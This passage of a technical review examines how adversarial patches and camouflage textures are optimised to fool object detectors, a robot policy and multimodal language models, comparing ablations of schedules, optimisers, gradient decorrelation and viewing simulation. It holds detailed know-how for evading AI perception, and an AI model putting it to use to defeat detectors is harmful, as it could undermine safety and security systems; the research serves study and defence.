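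Cheng, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the success rate against YOLOv5, averaged over the test distances. They tested some versions in print and some digitally.

| Version | Printed patch | Digital test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the new simulation nor multi-frequency optimisation | 22% | |
| New simulation only | 65% | 56% |
| New simulation and two stages | | 66% |
| New simulation, two stages and cropping | 74% | 73% |

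In print, the simulation added 43 points and the two multi-frequency techniques together added another 9. Digitally, the two stages added 10 points and cropping added 7. Most of the printed patch's improvement therefore came from a better simulation, although the method's title might suggest that balancing distances mattered most.

The gains from staging are also small compared with the effect of the random starting pattern. In another digital test, the researchers optimised two patterns without the multi-frequency techniques, changing only the starting pattern. The average success rates were 56% and 43%, a larger difference than either technique made. One pattern was better at short range and the other at long range, which fits the idea of a conflict between distances. With this much variation, a comparison between single runs can easily mislead. The full method beat the better of the two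 patterns by 17 points, but nobody knows how much a staged run varies with its starting pattern.

For the physical tests, people held a 72 × 50 cm print. Besides the main test, the researchers tried eight new distances, with a random pattern and no patch at all as controls. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the person:

| Distance | Full Distance Attack | Random pattern | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
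| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The optimised pattern averages 76%, or 72% without the result at 50 metres, which is uninformative because the detector misses almost everyone at that distance anyway.

Stage two was meant to handle near views, yet at 5 and 9 metres the pattern fails more often than it succeeds. This may be because the coarse structure was optimised for far views and fine detail could not fully make up for it. The failures could also arise because a close pedestrian gives the detector many more pixels, or because the cropping, by design, weakened the influence of near views.

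Clothing made with the same method hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 76% of front and back views, compared with 37% for an earlier full-body design. These figures use the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. When Cheng, Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, the newer clothing's success rate fell to 38%, because YOLOv5 drew small boxes around human-like shapes in the fabric. Patterns optimised against two other detectors had no such shapes, and their success rates fell by only 3 and 6 percentage points.

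### A schedule with five distances

Lee and colleagues provide the cleanest test of the order of distances, but they attacked a robot control policy rather than a detector. The policy is a neural network that turns images from a camera on the robot's wrist into movements of its gripper. In simulation, they optimised the texture of a mustard bottle so that the gripper would go to the bottle instead of its intended target, a can of tomato soup.

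Each optimisation run lasted 10,000 steps and started the gripper between 25 and 80 cm from the bottle. The coarse-to-fine version drew starting distances from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters determine where it peaks and how wide it is. The parameters changed four times, giving five stages. If 0 stands for 25 cm and 1 for 80 cm, the peaks lie at 74.5, 63.5, 52.5, 41.5 and 30.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 cm. Neighbouring stages overlap, but by the last stage the gripper hardly ever starts far from the bottle. Unlike Full Distance Attack, the schedule has no term that preserves the earlier coarse structure.

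Lee and colleagues compared optimising coarse structure first with the reverse order and with an unstaged run that sampled all distances evenly. They counted an attack as successful if the robot failed to reach the can.

| Starting distance | Far to near | Unstaged | Near to far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 65.6% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 36–47 cm | 77.0% | 70.4% | 61.6% |
| 47–58 cm | 83.4% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
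| 58–69 cm | 85.2% | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| 69–80 cm | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| Average | 81.8% | 75.4% | 69.4% |

The reversed schedule, which ran from near to far, did worse than no staging. If staging helped simply because it concentrates on one distance at a time, either order should have beaten the unstaged run. The last stage also did not simply overwrite the earlier ones, since the near-to-far run finished with the farthest views and still did worse on them than the far-to-near run, which finished with the nearest.

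Lee and colleagues explain this by the appearance of the textures. In the reversed run, the later far views blurred the fine detail that the near views had produced. This could lower success even when the robot starts far away, because it moves during an episode and sees the bottle from closer up. Because of this movement, the rows in the table show results by starting distance, not by a fixed viewing distance.

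In this case, far-to-near staging improved the results in every row without trading one distance for another, so it looks like a better way to search. The comparison uses hundreds of simulated episodes, so chance in the testing is a poor explanation for the six-point gap. However, Lee and colleagues report only one result for each schedule, and a lucky starting texture could matter here as much as it did for the pedestrian patterns. They also did not measure the conflict between distances themselves, but cite Full Distance Attack for it.

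It is unclear how well this carries over to detectors. A control policy has no priors or NMS, so the attack doesn't have to suppress many overlapping boxes at once. The distances also vary less, with the farthest starting point about three times as far away as the nearest, compared with ten times for the simulated pedestrians.

### A two-phase schedule that did worse

Staging can also weaken an attack. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to fool models that answer questions about driving scenes. The second-placed team, team_tong, added faint changes to the images from six car cameras and tested several versions of its optimisation. A continuous run of 100 steps scored 82.11 on the team's own measure of attack strength, whereas 50 warm-up steps followed by a second phase of 50 scored 76.21.

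The team attributes the drop of almost six points to the abrupt switch, which it believes discarded the optimiser's accumulated momentum. With momentum, each update follows a running total of past gradients, $v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient. A gradient from $k$ steps ago has the weight $\mu^k$. The team's final attack used $\mu = 0.3$, so a gradient loses more than 99% of its weight within four steps. With that setting, discarding the momentum would set the optimiser back only a few steps out of 100, which is too little to explain the drop convincingly. The explanation would be much more plausible for an earlier version of the attack, which used $\mu = 1$ and so kept every past gradient at full weight. The team did not test the explanation by keeping the momentum across the switch.

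The two-phase run may have been too short, with only 50 steps per phase. Its score is also not very reliable, because it comes from 20 scenes and the team's local scores could differ greatly from the official ones. One configuration scored 84.23 locally and 62.37 in the competition, while another scored 65.72 and 71.25. The description doesn't suggest that the two phases went from coarse to fine, so the result is not evidence against starting with coarse structure, though it is a reason to be careful with abrupt switches.

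The robot attack could not have had this problem with momentum. Each of its updates uses only the current gradient, so no past gradients carry over into a new stage.

Some schedules for attacking detectors are more gradual. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) optimise a patch to keep working when part of it is covered. They divide it into a grid and make random blocks transparent during optimisation, so that the remaining blocks have to work without them. The grid grows from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6. For each grid size, the chance of erasing a block rises from 20% to 50%, then drops back when the grid changes. At a 20% chance, the patch stays whole in about 41% of cases with the initial four blocks ($0.8^4$), but almost never with 36.

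This schedule changes the size of the damage but not the pattern's resolution. The finished patches withstood simulated occlusion much better than older ones. At an occlusion level of 0.2, the detector's AP was 27.74 with *DePatch*, 48.43 with T-SEA and 60.16 with the 2019 patch, although the three were within three points of each other without occlusion. These figures are for the complete method, which also includes a new loss, so they do not isolate the schedule's effect.

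### Raising the resolution in stages

The most direct way to optimise coarse structure first is to start with a low-resolution pattern and increase its resolution later. This approach does not seem to have been compared, in any published attack on a detector, with optimising at a fixed resolution under otherwise equal conditions.

The closest case is *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a digital attack that, like the one by Lapid and colleagues, has to estimate gradients from random trials. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it to the next size whenever progress stalls. This is meant to keep the patch as small as possible, not to fix its coarse structure early. The attack suppressed the original top class in 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 calls to the detector and a patch covering 8.3% of the image. Enlarging the patch adds pixels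 and also covers more of the image, so a gain after a change of size could come from either.

Starting with a small patch can also help an attack that estimates gradients from random trials. Doubling the patch's width and height quadruples the number of colour values, and these estimates generally get worse as that number grows. An attack that can backpropagate through the detector gets the exact gradient for all the pixels at once, so it would not benefit in the same way.

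*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a proper ablation of staged resolution in attacks on multimodal language models, which take images and text as input. The attack adds a faint perturbation to one picture so that a model describes it as if it were a second picture, the target. The perturbation keeps its full resolution for all 300 steps, and only the target's resolution changes. The program reduces the target to 56 × 56 pixels for the first 100 steps and 112 × 112 for the next 100, enlarging it again each time to fit the model's input. The last 100 steps use the full 224 × 224.

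Across 100 image pairs and five models, the average success rate was 81.4% with this schedule and 77.6% with the full target throughout. The gain was 1 percentage point on two of the models and 4 to 7 on the others. Three stages worked better than one, two, four or five.

Of nine combinations of resizing methods, nearest-neighbour interpolation in both directions worked best. It copies single pixels and so produces blocks with hard edges, which contain high frequencies. Smoother methods remove those frequencies more thoroughly, but they did worse. These results do not fit the usual explanation that the attack benefits from ignoring high frequencies at first. Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that smoothing corrupts the layout of the target. If they are right, the benefit comes from a simplified picture with crisp outlines, not from a lack of high frequencies as such.

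It would be fairly simple to change a detector attack so that it optimises a coarse pattern first and a finer one later. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) stores some of its vehicle textures at 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges each pixel to a 16 × 16 block to make a 512 × 512 texture, so the optimiser adjusts 3,072 numbers instead of 786,432. The resolution stays fixed throughout, but one could stop partway, treat each of the 512 × 512 pixels separately, and continue. The switch itself would not change the pattern, so the loss would not jump. Any stored momentum would also have to be expanded to the new resolution, because the optimiser would have 256 times as many variables.

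A staged run also needs to be compared with runs at more than one fixed resolution, because some scales work better than others. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, painted a simulated car with a tile of 16 × 16 coloured blocks. They varied the block size and repeated the tile to fill a texture 2,048 pixels wide. They compared random colours with colours chosen by a search that used only the detector's scores. The detector found a plain black car in 91% of the images.

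| Width of a block | Copies of the tile in each direction | Car found, random colours | Car found, searched colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 64 pixels | 2 | 71% | 51% |
| 32 pixels | 4 | 57% | 39% |
| 16 pixels | 8 | 59% | 47% |

Random colours in 32-pixel blocks hid the car more often than searched colours in 128-pixel blocks. A schedule that moved from large blocks to small ones could beat a fixed run at the final resolution just because it would pass through the best block size on the way. The number of copies of the tile also changes with the block size, so part of the difference may come from repetition. With more copies, the camera is more likely to capture a complete tile from any angle.

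## Optimisers, schedules and conflicting gradients

The optimiser uses each gradient to set the direction and size of the change in the pattern's colours, and a schedule adjusts the step size over time. Papers on patches often describe these settings in only a line or two, but in T-SEA, changes to two training settings account for more of the improvement than the paper's new components.

### How update rules treat a noisy gradient

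Because EOT uses a small random sample at each step, its gradient is only an estimate. Write $g$ for this estimate, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $\alpha$ for a fixed step size, and $\mu$ for a number that sets how slowly old gradients fade. The common update rules are:

| Method | Change to the pattern at each step |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | $-\eta g$ |
| Signed gradient (FGSM, BIM, PGD) | $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ |
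| Signed gradient with momentum (MIM) | $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$, where $v \leftarrow \mu v + g/\lVert g\rVert_1$ |
| Adam | $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{s}$, where $m$ and $s$ are running averages of $g$ and $g^2$ |

FGSM takes a single large step. BIM repeats small ones, and PGD is essentially BIM with a random start.

Suppose one colour value has a gradient of +1 in three of four views and −5 in the fourth. The average is −0.5, so raising the value lowers the average loss. If each step uses one view at random, SGD raises the value by $0.5\eta$ per step on average, though individual steps vary widely. A signed method ignores the gradient's size, so it lowers the value in three steps out of four and moves it the wrong way overall. Averaging all four views before taking the sign would fix this, and the momentum in MIM has a similar effect because it combines several recent gradients.

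Adam divides the average gradient, −0.5, by the square root of the average squared gradient, $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, so the value rises by about $0.19\eta$ per step. If all the views had the same gradient, the ratio would have magnitude 1 and the value would move by the full $\eta$, so Adam is slower where the views disagree.

Adam also partly compensates for gradients that are usually zero. In the earlier example of a pattern shrunk without smoothing, a stored pixel received a gradient in about one placement in fourteen. Compared with a pixel that always receives the same gradient, it moves 1/14 (7%) as fast with SGD and $1/\sqrt{14}$ (27%) as fast with Adam. But Adam keeps moving a pixel for several steps after it goes out of view, because at the usual setting the running average of its gradient shrinks by only a tenth per step.

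AdamW, which Bayer and colleagues used, also shrinks every optimised number slightly at each step. This is a standard way to regularise network weights, but when the numbers are colours, it pulls them weakly towards black.

Some attacks also limit how far each colour may move from its original value. After every update, *AdvMTO* (2026), an attack on 3D detectors for driving, resets any colour change outside the editable region and clips the remaining changes to the permitted range.

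### Learning-rate schedules and stopping

An Adam step changes a colour by at most roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so going from black (0) to white (1) takes at least about 100 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ and 10,000 at $\eta = 0.0001$. High rates allow large changes to the pattern, while low rates let it settle despite the noise. If the rate falls too early, the pattern will barely change after that, even if the optimiser hasn't yet found a good one.

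A step schedule lowers the rate at fixed times. Bayer and colleagues started at 0.01 and divided the rate by 10 every 50 epochs, in a run of 150. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly instead:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch and $T$ is the total number of epochs. In the same 150-epoch run, the cosine rate would be 0.0075 at epoch 50 and 0.0025 at epoch 100, whereas the step schedule drops to 0.001 and 0.0001 at those epochs. PaddleScience's *lr scheduler*, part of a library for scientific machine learning, can also add a warm-up before the cosine curve, raising the rate linearly from a low value.

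A plateau schedule lowers the learning rate when the loss gets stuck or starts to rise, according to the documentation of SpeechBrain, a speech-processing toolkit. Its patience is the number of epochs it waits before doing so. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) used Adam at 0.03 with a patience of 50 in a run of 200 epochs, so the schedule could lower the rate at most three times. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, started AdamW at 0.1 and halved the rate after only 5 epochs without improvement on held-out validation images.

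Their program would also have stopped the run after 20 such epochs. Early stopping saves time and limits overfitting to the training photographs. Their full method never triggered it, but that run lasted only about 400 updates (100 epochs of 240 images in batches of 64). *AdvMTO* instead finishes the run and then selects the saved version with the best validation score. Neither method prevents overfitting to the surrogate if the surrogate also provides the validation score.

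Patience can also apply to other changes, such as enlarging the patch. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, waiting less before each enlargement halved the number of calls to the detector and left success almost unchanged, at 77.7% compared with 77.5%. A separate shortcut in the query schedule reduced calls by only about a sixth and lowered success to 69.8%.

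Most of these runs start from random pixels. Kalidasu and Ganapathy instead used Xavier initialisation, a rule designed for network weights that draws small values around zero. With colours between 0 and 1, the patch would start almost black. They did not compare this method with ordinary noise. The random start can affect the result, as it did in Full Distance Attack, so comparing two initialisation methods would take several runs of each.

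### Changing the loss weights during a run

Penalty weights can also follow a schedule. A strong smoothness penalty at the start may flatten the random pixels before the detector's gradient has formed any useful structure. A warm-up avoids this by raising the weight gradually, for example as $\beta_t = \beta \min(1, t/W)$, which reaches $\beta$ after $W$ epochs.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) changes a weight in the opposite direction. Its patches are partly transparent, and a penalty makes them less conspicuous. The penalty's weight starts high and stays fixed until the loss has remained below a threshold, such as 0.1, for at least five iterations. The weight then falls so that the optimiser can strengthen the attack. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks a traffic-sign classifier. According to the paper, a warm-up scheduler and a colour-based gate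 allow the attack to reach high success quickly while keeping the patch hard to notice.

Adjusting the loss weights during a run can have very little measured benefit. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts them throughout the run and calls this important for balancing the objectives. In its ablation, removing the adjustment raised the detection score from 23.61 to 23.90 on YOLOv5, from 29.27 to 29.66 on Faster R-CNN, and from 32.08 to 32.18 on SSD, a one-stage detector. Differences of 0.1 to 0.4 points could easily come from the random start.

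### Two training settings in T-SEA

Huang and colleagues designed T-SEA to make patches work on detectors other than the surrogate. Before adding anything new, they changed two settings in the 2019 recipe of Thys and colleagues and called the result an enhanced baseline. They then added the "self-ensemble" components that give the method its name, which randomly vary the images, the surrogate and the patch. These are the AP values for patches optimised on YOLOv2:

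| Recipe | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Average of all seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 5.66 | 43.38 | 39.27 | 41.28 | 36.46 |
| Two settings changed | 3.61 | 9.77 | 29.73 | 23.82 | 16.59 |
| Full T-SEA | 1.73 | 6.91 | 16.38 | 20.55 | 9.16 |

The two settings lowered average black-box AP by 19.87 points, and the new components lowered it by another 7.43. The settings therefore account for about 73% of the total improvement, ranging from 42% on Faster R-CNN to 92% on YOLOv5. This share also depends on the order of the changes. The components might have gained more if Huang and colleagues had added them to the old recipe first, because there was more room for improvement.

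One of the two settings was the learning-rate schedule. The old plateau rule could lower the rate too early at a saddle point, where the loss barely changes for a while because the gradient is close to zero, even though the loss can still fall in some direction. The lower rate then makes the saddle point harder to leave. If leaving requires changing some colours by 0.2, Adam could do this in about 7 steps at a rate of 0.03, but would need at least 670 at 0.0003.

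The replacement rule, as printed, multiplies the rate by a decay factor when

$$\ell_t - \ell_{t-1} < \epsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}}{\ell_t} < \epsilon_2,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the mean loss in epoch $t$ and both thresholds are 0.0001. Read literally, the rule also lowers the rate whenever the loss falls. If the loss drops from 0.50 to 0.40, the left-hand sides are −0.10 and −0.25, so both conditions hold. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.45, neither does. With a decay factor of 0.5, ten good epochs in a row would cut the rate to about a thousandth of its starting value.

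Huang and colleagues wanted the learning rate to decline more steadily, so they probably meant the opposite sign or an absolute value. A comparable rule in SpeechBrain subtracts the current loss from the past loss, so a large improvement does not change the rate. Huang and colleagues' released code is a safer guide to the schedule than the printed formula.

The other setting Huang and colleagues changed was the size of the patch during optimisation. They reduced the ratio of the patch's side to the person's box from 0.2 to 0.15. For a box 300 pixels long, the patch's side shrinks from 60 to 45 pixels and the patch loses 44% of its area. They argue that a suitable scale produces broader patterns that survive resizing. In a figure caption, however, they attribute the faster and deeper fall in AP to a *large* training scale. The caption is probably wrong, because the method section and the list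 of settings both describe a reduction.

In the paper's training curves, each setting helps and the two work best together, but the comparison in the AP table changes both at once. That comparison may also involve other changes. The new recipe's formulas include a TV penalty but no NPS penalty and average the confidence scores, whereas the 2019 loss includes both penalties and uses the highest score.

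The split is also hard to check with another surrogate. In the YOLOv5 ablation, the enhanced baseline is listed with an AP of 13.39 on the surrogate and 48.25 on other detectors, but elsewhere the paper gives the same figures for the 2019 recipe. If the row label is wrong, as seems likely, this ablation measures the new components against the 2019 recipe and provides no evidence about the two settings.

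### Comparing optimisers

Huang and colleagues also combined each recipe with five update rules, using YOLOv5 as the surrogate. The new recipe here is the full T-SEA, including its self-ensemble components.

| Update rule | Surrogate, 2019 recipe | Surrogate, T-SEA | Other detectors, 2019 recipe | Other detectors, T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 13.39 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| SGD | 20.39 | 1.66 | 55.97 | 15.85 |
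| MIM | 11.91 | 1.43 | 33.51 | 15.43 |
| BIM | 8.47 | 1.62 | 32.93 | 19.15 |
| PGD | 13.58 | 1.60 | 38.70 | 18.06 |

The choice of optimiser seems to matter much less with T-SEA than with the old recipe. Across optimisers, black-box AP ranges from 32.93 to 55.97 with the old recipe, but only from 15.43 to 19.59 with T-SEA. SGD moves from last place to second, and Adam, the usual default, ends up last. Anyone choosing an optimiser from the old recipe's results would have rejected SGD for a weakness that largely disappears when the rest of the recipe changes.

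This may be because the old schedule limited some update rules more than others. The table cannot confirm this, since T-SEA also changes the patch size and adds new components. Running all five rules on the enhanced baseline alone would be a better test.

Small differences in the table mean little. BIM and PGD normally differ only in their starting point, and here every patch starts at random, yet their black-box results with the old recipe are almost 6 points apart. Unless the implementations differ in some other way, that gap is a rough guide to how much two runs of nearly the same method can vary. The whole range with T-SEA is only 4 points. (*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 benchmark, nevertheless counts T-SEA with Adam, MIM and PGD as three attacks.)

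A much broader experiment also found little difference between update rules. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) optimised textures for ten kinds of object in a game engine, varying the detector, weather and camera path. They sampled 100 combinations and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object without an attack. In the remaining 86, success rates for FGSM, PGD and two more elaborate signed-gradient attacks ranged from 41% to 57%, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.51). The attack algorithm explained about 2% of the statistical model's fit, compared with 22% for the type of object and 10% for the camera path.

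With only about 21 combinations per algorithm, though, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 15 points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. It also did not include Adam or SGD, the two rules whose ranking reversed most clearly in T-SEA.

### Sparse gradients on a 3D texture

On a 3D object, part of the texture often gets no gradient. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) studied this with a simulated car and YOLOv3 as the surrogate. As with a shrunken patch, the renderer samples only a few scattered points of a distant car's texture, and an ordinary update leaves the points between them unchanged.

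Their remedy, nearest gradient calibration, fills the gaps:

1. Render the car and record which texture points the renderer reads.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient at those points.
3. For every other editable point, find the nearest point that has a gradient.
4. Copy that gradient if the distance is within a search radius $\tau$. Otherwise leave the gradient at zero.

In a row of seven texture points, the renderer might read only points 2 and 6, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.2. If $\tau = 1$, points 1 and 3 also receive 0.4, points 5 and 7 receive −0.2, and point 4 still has no gradient. A distant view then changes small blocks of the texture instead of isolated points, while a near view can still adjust points separately.

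Liang and colleagues tried radii from 0 to 16. As the radius grew, results improved and then got worse. They attribute the decline to gradients spreading beyond the local surface. Their ablation does not compare calibration with a renderer that averages neighbouring texture points, which would also fill the gaps, so it is unclear whether calibration works any better.

### Conflicting gradients

Gradients from different views can also push the same colours in opposite directions. If the optimiser takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_1$ of one view's loss, the loss of another view, with gradient $g_2$, changes by approximately $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so it rises when the dot product is negative. *HarmoGS* (2026), a study of 3D scene reconstruction, points out that using one view at a time only hides such conflicts. The higher loss shows up later, when the program samples the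 other view.

The second technique from Liang and colleagues, loss-prioritised gradient decorrelation, computes a separate gradient for each view in a batch. It sorts the views by loss, so the view in which the attack is weakest comes first. That view's gradient stays unchanged. From each later gradient, the program subtracts any part that lies along the gradients it has already processed:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp} \rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}.$$

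It then averages the results.

Take a texture with just two numbers. The harder view has $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and the easier one $g_2 = (-1, 2)$. Their dot product is −2, and $\lVert g_1 \rVert^2 = 4$, so

$$g_2^{\perp} = (-1, 2) - \frac{-2}{4}(2, 0) = (0, 2).$$

The average of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$, whereas the plain average of the original gradients is $(0.5, 1)$. Each view's loss initially falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its original gradient with the update direction. With the plain average, the rates are 1 for the harder view and 1.5 for the easier one, and after decorrelation they are 2 and 1.

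The method removes agreement as well as conflict. If the easier view had $g_2 = (1, 2)$, it would partly agree with the harder view, but the projection would again leave $(0, 2)$ and the update would again be $(1, 1)$. The plain average, $(1.5, 1)$, would be better for both views, with rates of 3 and 3.5 instead of 2 and 3. Liang and colleagues remove agreement deliberately, because they consider repeated gradients from similar views a source of instability. But agreement among many views may be a good reason to move further in the shared direction.

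Decorrelation also does not guarantee that every view improves. With $g_2 = (-2, 1)$, the combined direction is $(1, 0.5)$. The easier view's rate is −1.5, so its loss rises. Only the hardest view is certain to improve for a small enough step, because all the other processed gradients are at right angles to its own. Even that guarantee does not strictly hold with Adam, which Liang and colleagues used, because Adam rescales each component of the gradient separately.

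Their ablation gives these AP values for the car:

| Version | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 11.75 | 40.95 |
| Gradient calibration only | 3.45 | 18.33 |
| Gradient decorrelation only | 8.63 | 31.63 |
| Both | 2.16 | 14.57 |

Calibration alone achieves about 86% of the full improvement on both detectors. Decorrelation helps less, but adding it to calibration lowers AP by a further 1.3 and 3.8 points. Calibration adds 18% to the time per iteration and decorrelation adds 4.6%, so neither slows optimisation much.

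The full method's AP of 2.16 was measured at 10 metres, so the ablation does not show whether calibration achieves its purpose of making the attack more even across distances. The full method did work at every distance tested from 5 to 15 metres, with AP between 1.24 and 3.87. Liang and colleagues also found that decorrelation worked better with larger batches, up to 40 views. However, a larger batch also makes a plain average less noisy, so this result is weaker evidence for decorrelation than it seems.

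Gradients from different surrogate models can also conflict. Liu and colleagues, who used four surrogate detectors, process all the gradients together instead of in order. Their method makes the gradients perpendicular and equal in length, then adds them with larger weights for detectors that are harder to fool. For example, the gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$ become about $(2.06, 0.51)$ and $(-0.51, 2.06)$. With equal weights, their average is $(0.77, 1.29)$, and the two losses initially fall at rates of 1.54 and 1.80, both faster than with the average of the original gradients.

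Some of this gain comes from a longer update. Liu and colleagues' formula does not shorten the combined gradient when detectors conflict strongly, although they say it does, which would make the optimiser take smaller steps. A plain average shrinks as gradients cancel out, but the average of perpendicular gradients of equal length has the same length however much the original gradients disagreed. The method can also magnify trivial differences. If two detectors have gradients of $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 0.1)$, it strengthens the difference about 40 times relative to the direction they share.

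Liu and colleagues apply the method separately to small squares of the texture, because detectors may agree about a car's roof and disagree about its doors. This made a clear difference:

| Size of each region | Success on surrogates | Success on other convolutional detectors | Success on transformer-based detectors | Seconds per optimisation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texture | 62.90% | 70.95% | 73.72% | 1.27 |
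| 64 × 64 pixels | 67.92% | 75.26% | 76.41% | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 70.81% | 76.01% | 76.83% | 1.42 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 76.81% | 82.08% | 79.99% | 1.89 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 76.55% | 82.15% | 79.85% | 5.23 |

The gain stops at 16 × 16 pixels, but the computation required continues to increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best size depends on the texture map and on the scale of features such as tyre edges and window corners.

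They also compared their method with adding the gradients directly, in attacks that combined a detector with a model for a different task. When the second surrogate was a depth-estimation model, alignment made the attack on both models stronger. The detector's AP for the car was 64.54 with plain addition and 46.13 with alignment, and the error in the estimated depth rose from 20.42 to 56.68. But losses for different tasks can have gradients of very different sizes, and the larger gradient dominates when they are simply added. Rescaling the gradients to equal length before adding them, without making them perpendicular, would show how much of the improvement comes from resolving conflicts.

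## Simulating viewing conditions during optimisation

Whatever the optimiser and schedule, the gradient comes from images that the rendering function $R_\theta$ produces, so the optimiser can prepare a pattern only for changes that this function imitates. A real pattern goes through many changes on its way from the stored file to the detector:

| Stage | Effect on the pattern | Common simulation |
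|---|---|---|
| Printing | shifted colours, fewer saturated ones | random brightness and contrast, or an NPS penalty |
| Placement and pose | tilt, rotation, change of size | random rotation, scale and perspective |
| Cloth | folds that bend or hide parts | random smooth warping |
| Lighting | shadows, reflections, coloured light | random brightness, or a 3D renderer |
| Air | colours closer to that of the sky | usually none |
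| Lens and sensor | blur and noise | random noise |
| Camera software | sharpening, contrast changes, compression | usually none |

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much these changes can weaken a patch. They optimised patches for five objects, including a model car, a stop sign and a cup, and tested each patch both pasted into the image and printed as a sticker. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the printed ones. Printing and photographing the patches removed more than three quarters of their effect. The group used two older attacks with default settings, so the patches might have kept more of their effect with a more careful simulation.

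Photographs of printed patches differed from the digital originals in 99.34% of pixels. This measure counts even the smallest change in a pixel, and 78.26% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The largest difference in any one pixel distinguishes the two cases more clearly. On a scale of 0 to 255, it averaged 221 between the photographed prints and the originals, and 75 between successive photographs.

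### Wider ranges and their cost

With EOT, the researcher has to choose how wide a range of viewing conditions to average over. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.2 when upright and 0.9 when tilted, while a compromise pattern has a loss of 0.4 in both positions. If half of the real views are tilted, the compromise is better, with an average loss of 0.40 instead of 0.55. If no real views are tilted, the compromise has twice the loss of the first pattern.

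Simulating a wider range of viewing conditions also makes optimisation harder. Each batch contains fewer examples of any one condition, and gradients from different conditions are more likely to conflict. The optimiser can therefore produce a pattern that performs worse across the range than the best possible one.

The simulated conditions also need to resemble real ones. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used rotations of up to 20 degrees and random scaling to represent uncertain placement and print size. To represent variation in printer colours and outdoor lighting, they varied brightness by up to 0.1 either way, multiplied contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and added noise. They also added artificial snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves. Their brightness and contrast ranges are symmetrical around the original image, but many physical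 effects change an image in only one direction, such as haze, which lowers contrast, and blur, which removes detail.

Cheng and colleagues, who developed Full Distance Attack, tested whether stronger random variation could replace an accurate simulation of distance. They took an earlier attack, Adv-Tshirt, and made its random colour changes and noise three times and then ten times as strong. The printed patches' average success rate at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres fell from 22% to 10% and then 8%. A random pattern achieved 5%, so the strongest randomisation removed most of the benefit of optimising. Noise is probably a poor substitute because it adds fine detail to the image instead of removing it as distance does.

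### Posters, shirts and paper dolls

Wu and colleagues ran the most extensive early test of printed patterns on people. They photographed people holding ten posters at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They took 630 photographs in total, including some without a poster. Seven posters showed optimised patches, and the other three were controls: a white sheet, a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that resembled the YOLOv2 patch, and the YOLOv2 patch itself held upside down.

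The standard YOLOv2 patch, optimised with random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation, position and shear, gave the lowest AP overall. A second version, optimised without these changes and only resized to fit each person, was less effective by AP, but the gap was smaller by success rate. The random changes therefore seem to have helped less than the usual emphasis on EOT would suggest, possibly because the 10,000 training photographs already contained people of many sizes in many kinds of light. The posters were also flat, so they didn't test the patch's resistance to folding.

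The upside-down poster performed poorly, although it had the same colours, contrast and shapes as the best one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the patch exploits specific behaviour of the detector, and that a busy texture of similar scale is not enough. The upside-down poster is a stronger control than a grey or random patch, which differs from the optimised one in many ways.

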